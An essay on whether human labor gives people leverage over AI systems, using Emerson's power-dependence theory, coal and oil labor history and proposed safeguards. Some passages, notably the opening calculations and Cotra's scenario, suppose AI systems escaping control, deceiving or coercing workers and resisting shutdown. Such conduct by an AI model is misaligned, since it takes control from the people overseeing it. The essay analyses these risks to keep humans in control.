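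AI systems could run without the grid if each chip had its own solar panel and battery. Solar panels can last 30 years, and the supply of chips might not run out soon either. AI systems running on 10,000 chips, each with a five-year life, would use up 2,000 chips a year. At that rate, a million salvaged chips would last 500 years if they didn't deteriorate in storage, or 50 years if nine in ten were useless.

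The robots are more likely to fail first. If there are two robots, each out of order 10% of the time, and their breakdowns are independent, both will be out of order 1% of the time. That would probably happen within months, and then nothing could repair either of them. With ten such robots, the chance that all are broken at once is one in ten billion. The most dangerous stage is therefore the beginning, when there are few robots. Few of today's robots can move around and repair things.

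The starting point also favors the AI. The strongest models today run on many chips. A server with eight accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night, so the server would need about 125 panels, plus batteries. Two robots would have to collect and connect them before the existing power failed, unless someone had already built a data center with its own solar supply.

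If a salvaging population got through those first months, it might have decades before its chips ran out. That would give it time for a lot of slow trial and error in a fab, provided it could also keep making robots.

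## What the need for human labor does for human control of AI

AI systems still need people to keep their chips, power plants and robots working. Samsung's workers used a similar need for their labor to win large bonuses. It is much less certain that workers could use it to influence how AI systems behave or how their owners use them.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, put the basic idea into a pair of equations:

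Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

In the sociologist Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if B badly wants something A can provide, and less if B can get it elsewhere. Emerson left open how these two factors combine because he thought only evidence could settle that.

One of his examples is about two children who have nobody else to play with. They need each other equally, so they take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighborhood and makes friends with only one of them, who now has an alternative and slowly begins to dominate, although the other is as good a playmate as before. A robot that could change a vacuum pump in a chip factory would be like the third child. The technicians would be as skilled as ever, but the company would need them less.

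Emerson concluded that power belongs to a relation and not to a person, so calling somebody powerful means little without saying over whom. AI companies depend on human work, which gives the workers some power over them. People in turn depend on the electricity, goods and information that computers help produce, which gives power over them to whoever controls the computers. The controller is usually a company or a government, but it could one day be an AI system.

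The second kind of dependence makes it expensive to switch a system off. Suppose the managers of a carmaker suspect that their AI ordering system has a 1% chance of causing a £5 billion disaster in the coming week. The expected loss is £50 million. If a week without the system stops production and costs £108 million, the Cyber Monitoring Centre's figure for JLR, the managers would save money on average by leaving it on. If staff could build half the cars without it, the week would cost £54 million and the choice would be nearly even. (The disaster and its probability are invented.)

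Such power can go unnoticed for years because it shows only when one side demands something the other doesn't want to give. Emerson worked mainly from research on small groups, so his equations are more useful for asking who needs whom in an economy than for measuring how much.

### Employers, states and AI systems

Workers might want to influence their employer, their government or an AI system with aims of its own. A strike at an AI company costs it money, which puts pressure on its managers, and they may agree to change how they train or use their models. If a model had already escaped the managers' control, their agreement would achieve little. The AI system would have a reason to give way only if it ran short of something it needed for its aims, such as chips or repairs.

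In each case, four conditions have to hold before labor gives people a real hold over the other side.

| Condition | Employer | State | AI system with its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is needed | Output falls soon after workers leave | Tax collection, administration or security breaks down | Power, chips or repairs run out before it reaches its aims |
| Workers know what is at stake | They know what the company is doing | They can recognize an illegal order | They know that an AI system is behind their instructions, and why |
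| Workers can act together | They have a union or another way to agree | Many soldiers, officials or citizens refuse at once | They can coordinate across companies and countries, outside channels the system controls |
| Replacements are lacking | No spare staff, robots or other sites | No loyal troops, outside workers or machines | No robots, stockpiles or more willing people |

With AI, the hardest condition to meet is often that workers know what is at stake. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see the crowd, but a technician who reseats an accelerator can't tell whether the model running on it is designing a medicine or planning a fraud. The workers Cotra imagined, with head cameras and earpieces, might know even less, because the system instructing them would also choose what to tell them.

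Workers may also find it difficult to act together, because AI production spans many countries. Miners in North Carolina, chip technicians in Taiwan and electricians in Texas have different employers, unions and laws. They have no obvious reason to strike on the same day, and they may not know that they are part of the same supply chain.

### Strikes, refusals, reports and switches

A strike is the best-known way to use this leverage, but it needs many people and some time. Other ways need fewer people, and different kinds of automation remove those options.

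| Route | How it works | Automation that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding work | Enough workers stay away to stop production | Robots and agents that can do the bottleneck tasks |
| Refusing an order | The person who has to carry it out says no | Agents, drones and other machines that act on orders directly |
| Noticing and reporting | Somebody sees something wrong and tells others | AI that does the work and also checks it |
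| Physical access | Somebody on site opens a breaker or keeps back a spare part | Unstaffed sites, remote control, robots that handle repairs and spare parts |

Refusal to obey orders matters most in armies and governments. *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people. Factory robots alone wouldn't have this effect, since a government that automated all its car plants would still need soldiers willing to obey.

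Reporting can work with a single person, which makes it more robust than a strike, but the chance that somebody speaks up depends on how many people know. If 1,000 people are involved in a secret and illegal project, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is over 99.99%. If agents do most of the work and only ten people are involved, it falls to about 10%. (This assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues seldom do.)

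The AI industry is automating these routes in an awkward order. Agents already write most of the code at leading companies, and software picks out the few transcripts that people read, but much of the repair work in data centers and fabs still requires people. If this continues, researchers, who best understand what the models are doing, will lose their importance first. Technicians and electricians will keep their ability to shut down the machines longer, but they usually have little idea what the machines are computing.

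AI systems might themselves refuse some orders. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, forbids it to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust*. If Claude's training makes it follow this rule, it could stop a plot that human staff would have gone along with. But whatever persuades one copy of a model to help will probably persuade the others, whereas soldiers each have their own conscience. Whoever controls the training could also remove the rule.

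### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case that people's influence rests on their usefulness. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function, so they can't neglect people too badly for too long. The second reason is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people.

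The paper's example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it because customers have money, and most customers have money because they do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output is paid to workers. If AI did most of the work, workers would receive less of this money, and what people wanted would have less effect on what companies made.

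The human part in building and running AI can shrink without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to a faster competitor that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. If young people decided against becoming electricians because they expected robots to take over, the resulting shortage of electricians would increase the need for robots.

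Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. As a remedy, the state could tax AI companies and pay people an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes. In Emerson's terms, the payments would increase the state's power over citizens at a time when citizens were losing power over the state.

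A related argument, the intelligence curse, deals with the incentives of governments and companies. It is named after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. A government funded by oil has less reason to pay for schools, since educated workers produce little of its revenue. If AI did nearly all the work, governments could get their revenue from a few AI companies, and companies would have no reason to pay or train people.

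The share of government revenue that comes from companies could be a warning sign. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil brings in about 30% of Norway's state revenue and about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

But oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither was a democracy. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. One explanation is that Oman's rulers feared a revolt and spent money to prevent it. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and it saved much of the income in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

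People can have influence over a government that doesn't need much of their work. Those who warn of an intelligence curse accept this, but they expect a government that relies on AI to be harder to resist than one that relies on oil. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and its rulers know that the oil may run out. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a revolt hopeless, and the income from AI need not run out.

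Both arguments depend on AI becoming able to do nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If Lee is right that robots will need human help for decades, many workers will keep some leverage for that long. The arguments describe plausible incentives, but no economy in history could have done without most of its people, so the best available test is to look at a smaller change.

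### Coal miners and oil workers

Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, links the growth of democracy in industrial countries to how coal was transported. By the late nineteenth century, most factories, trains and power stations depended on coal carried from a few regions along narrow rail and canal routes. Large numbers of people worked at the junctions of these routes, and they could cut off a country's energy by stopping work. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in major industries.

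Miners were also hard to supervise. A pair typically worked alone in an underground chamber and decided for themselves where to cut. Miners, railway workers and dockers learned to strike together. After strikes in the German coalfields in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line and supported labor reforms. Mitchell argues that the threat to energy supplies helped push owners and politicians into accepting welfare programs and votes for all.

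After the Second World War, American planners promoted switching from coal to oil in Western Europe, partly to weaken the miners. Oil needed fewer workers for the same amount of energy because underground pressure pushed it to the surface, and those workers stayed in view of their managers. Pumps and pipelines replaced many railway workers. If a strike stopped one oilfield, tankers could load somewhere else. Strikers had been able to block the single trunk line that coal moved along, but oil moved through a network more like a grid, with several paths between two points.

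AI has features of both coal and oil. Chips are like coal, because a few companies make them at a few sites and customers can't quickly switch to other suppliers. Computing is more like oil, because if the technicians at one data center went on strike, the owner could send much of the work to another, perhaps in another country. A small group of workers in the chip industry may therefore have more leverage than a much larger group spread over many data centers.

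Mitchell's own examples show that oil workers could still find points to block. In 1948 strikers in Iraq shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied the fuel for other stations on the pipeline, and union guards kept any gasoline from leaving the site. After two weeks, the company surrounded the station with machine guns and armored cars and cut off the food supply. The strikers then set out to march to Baghdad, 250 kilometers away, but the police trapped them on the way, and the strike was defeated. In Haifa in 1936, the British had beaten a strike by replacing the strikers with navy engineers on the trains and other workers at the port and refinery.

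The Iranian revolution is a more serious problem for Mitchell's history. *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) argues that the scale of Iran's oil strikes in 1978 and 1979 contradicts the claim that the physical properties of oil prevent workers from organizing. Iran produced five to six million barrels a day with about 2.3% of its workforce, or 4.5% including subcontractors, according to Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. That is roughly 80,000 people, or 160,000 with subcontractors. *Reasons to Revolt* (Jafari, 2014) describes how their strikes paralyzed the state and prepared the way for the Shah's fall. The workers also knew how much they could disrupt, so they met the second condition in the table above.

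The oil workers had organized mass strikes but had not created an independent organization, and they had less control over what came next. A strike committee took over running oil production, which gave authority to a revolutionary council that Ayatollah Khomeini had set up, according to Jafari's *Centrality of class independence*. *Fluid History* (Jafari, 2018) concludes that Khomeini was able to determine the outcome of the revolution by taking control of the strikes.

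Iran therefore weakens the part of Mitchell's argument that rests on the properties of oil itself. Oil may have made strikes harder to organize, but organization and beliefs decided whether they happened and who benefited. The rest of the history holds up better. Owners and governments had good reason to look for a supply that fewer workers could interrupt, and a company that depends on a small group of chip technicians has the same reason today.

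Mitchell's account is also somewhat encouraging, because people can keep what they win while others need them, even after that need ends. European miners lost most of their leverage, but citizens kept the vote and much of the welfare state.

### Rights that do not depend on work

One objection to the whole argument is that people can have power and legal protection without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and receive an income from the state, and in many countries politicians are afraid to offend them. Laws also protect children and people too ill to work. A government can order a company to close a data center, and the police can cut off its electricity, even if the technicians there don't strike.

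Much of this is right, so people wouldn't automatically lose control of AI when it stopped needing their labor. Shareholders and governments could still give orders, but somebody would have to carry them out. If the police, the courts and the power company mostly relied on AI systems, enforcing a law against one AI system would depend on whether the others were willing to do it.

Pensioners have always lived in countries that needed their children to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and may stop working if that need disappears. Amodei runs Anthropic, which is helping to bring this change about. Norway, an oil-rich democracy, is the most hopeful comparison, but it gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil and still needs people to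 run the country.

The objection is strongest for the near future, in countries where courts and elections already work well. Over time, rights that nobody has the power to defend may be easy to take away. That is a reason to write protections into law while people still have leverage, as workers did in the age of coal.

### Workers under someone else's control

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for essential physical work. They could deceive some people and force others to build the equipment that would eventually replace human workers, perhaps in secret. She concludes that people should not wait for AI to become self-sufficient before putting safeguards in place.

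Emerson's equations allow for this because they cover each side's dependence on the other. A technician may be essential to a power station but depend on its owner for wages, food and safety. If the technician would starve in a week and the station could run for a month without the technician, the technician will probably give in first. Slave owners needed their slaves' work, but that need did not free the slaves. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said he hoped people wouldn't put up with living under an AI system's instructions, but he didn't explain how they would refuse.

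Paying workers to stay loyal might attract less attention than forcing them to. Suppose an AI-run industry earns $100 billion a year and spends a tenth of that on such payments. If it needs ten million people, each gets an extra $1,000 a year, which won't persuade many to ignore something terrible, but if it needs only 1,000, each gets an extra $10 million a year.

Each worker matters more when the workforce is smaller, and a thousand people can agree on a plan more easily than ten million. But a small group is also easier to pay, watch, threaten or replace. Something milder happened in the Samsung dispute, when a court ordered unions to keep essential staff at work. So the number of people a process needs is a poor measure of their power, and the last few workers might be the least free to use it.

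Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the work and nobody knows whether the remaining people are replaceable. That uncertainty could protect people for a while, because an AI system trying to survive might not risk doing without them when a mistake could destroy it. But each factory that ran well without people would reduce that risk, and companies are likely to build such factories for ordinary commercial reasons.

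### Ways to keep some leverage

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. The measures below would protect different parts of people's influence, and none would protect all of it.

Governments could regularly survey the AI stack, as Cotra wanted, to count the people it still depends on. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure AI's share of economic output and of major company decisions. Amodei wants faster data on jobs lost to AI, and Anthropic already publishes figures on how customers use its models. Such a survey would cost little compared with a single data center. People could learn from it that their leverage was shrinking, but it would not preserve that leverage. Companies may keep the figures secret, as Meta did with its job numbers in Louisiana. A company could also use a detailed list of irreplaceable workers to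 decide whose work to automate first, and an attacker could use it to decide whom to threaten.

Laws could require people to approve certain decisions or to be on duty at certain sites. Nuclear plants already have such requirements, and unions at Hyundai and American ports have tried to limit automation. Keeping two people on duty around the clock at each of 500 data centers would take about 4,200 people. At $150,000 each, they would cost $630 million a year, which is less than 4% of the estimated $18 billion cost of one campus the size of the one in Abilene.

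At data centers, keeping such a post meaningful is therefore harder than paying for it. A person who has to approve 1,000 decisions an hour has 3.6 seconds for each and will soon approve nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the more a rule costs in lost profit, the harder companies will try to get around it, and that countries without the rule may grow richer and more powerful. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. A required post preserves the power to refuse and to report only if the person in it understands the decision and can say no without being fired.

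**Practicing manual fallback** helps people produce essential goods without an AI system, so they depend on it less and lose less by switching it off. This is Emerson's second way to balance a relation, which is to find an alternative source. Practice takes staff time and equipment. A company like JLR may gain too little to pay for this, so a government that wants a stronger fallback may have to require or fund it.

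Some equipment has no manual mode, so people can't go back to working by hand everywhere, but they don't always have to. In most of CISA's industrial examples, AI only advises the people who operate the older code. A plant that kept its older code working could switch off its AI and continue on ordinary computers, which would be much easier than running without computers. This will remain possible only as long as engineers keep the old system up to date and know how to use it.

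A company could regularly shut down an AI system, or the data center it runs on, to check that the people in charge have the authority, access and knowledge to do it. Suppose a campus earns $10 billion a year, or about $1.1 million an hour. Four tests a year, each with an hour off and an hour to restart, would cost about $9 million. Customers who rely on the system would lose more, but they would also learn which of their services fail without it.

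A switch on one campus won't stop a model that also runs on others, and a successful test on a cooperative system is little evidence that the switch would work on one that tries to prevent its own shutdown. The switch would also give great power to whoever controlled it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest distributing data centers and the main parts of the chip supply chain among democratic countries, so that no single group can take over. That would make it harder to seize power, but it would also make a complete shutdown harder to organize.

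**AI developers could agree to slow down.** A slower pace would give governments time to put the other measures in place before people lost the leverage to demand them. It would also delay the medical and economic benefits of better AI. Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow down, and expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. One company could pause alone immediately, but that would mostly just let another take the lead.

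Amodei thinks even a substantial slowdown is untenable. He argues that authoritarian countries would continue if companies in democratic countries stopped, and that there is no good way to enforce an agreement with them. He would rather deny those countries chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully. Anthropic, his company, is more hopeful about an agreement but concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build.

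Human labor could make such an agreement easier to check. A large secret training run currently needs a building full of accelerators, crews to construct it, and technicians to replace broken parts. Inspectors could look for the building, and any of the workers could report it. As robots take over more of those jobs, fewer people will be able to report it.
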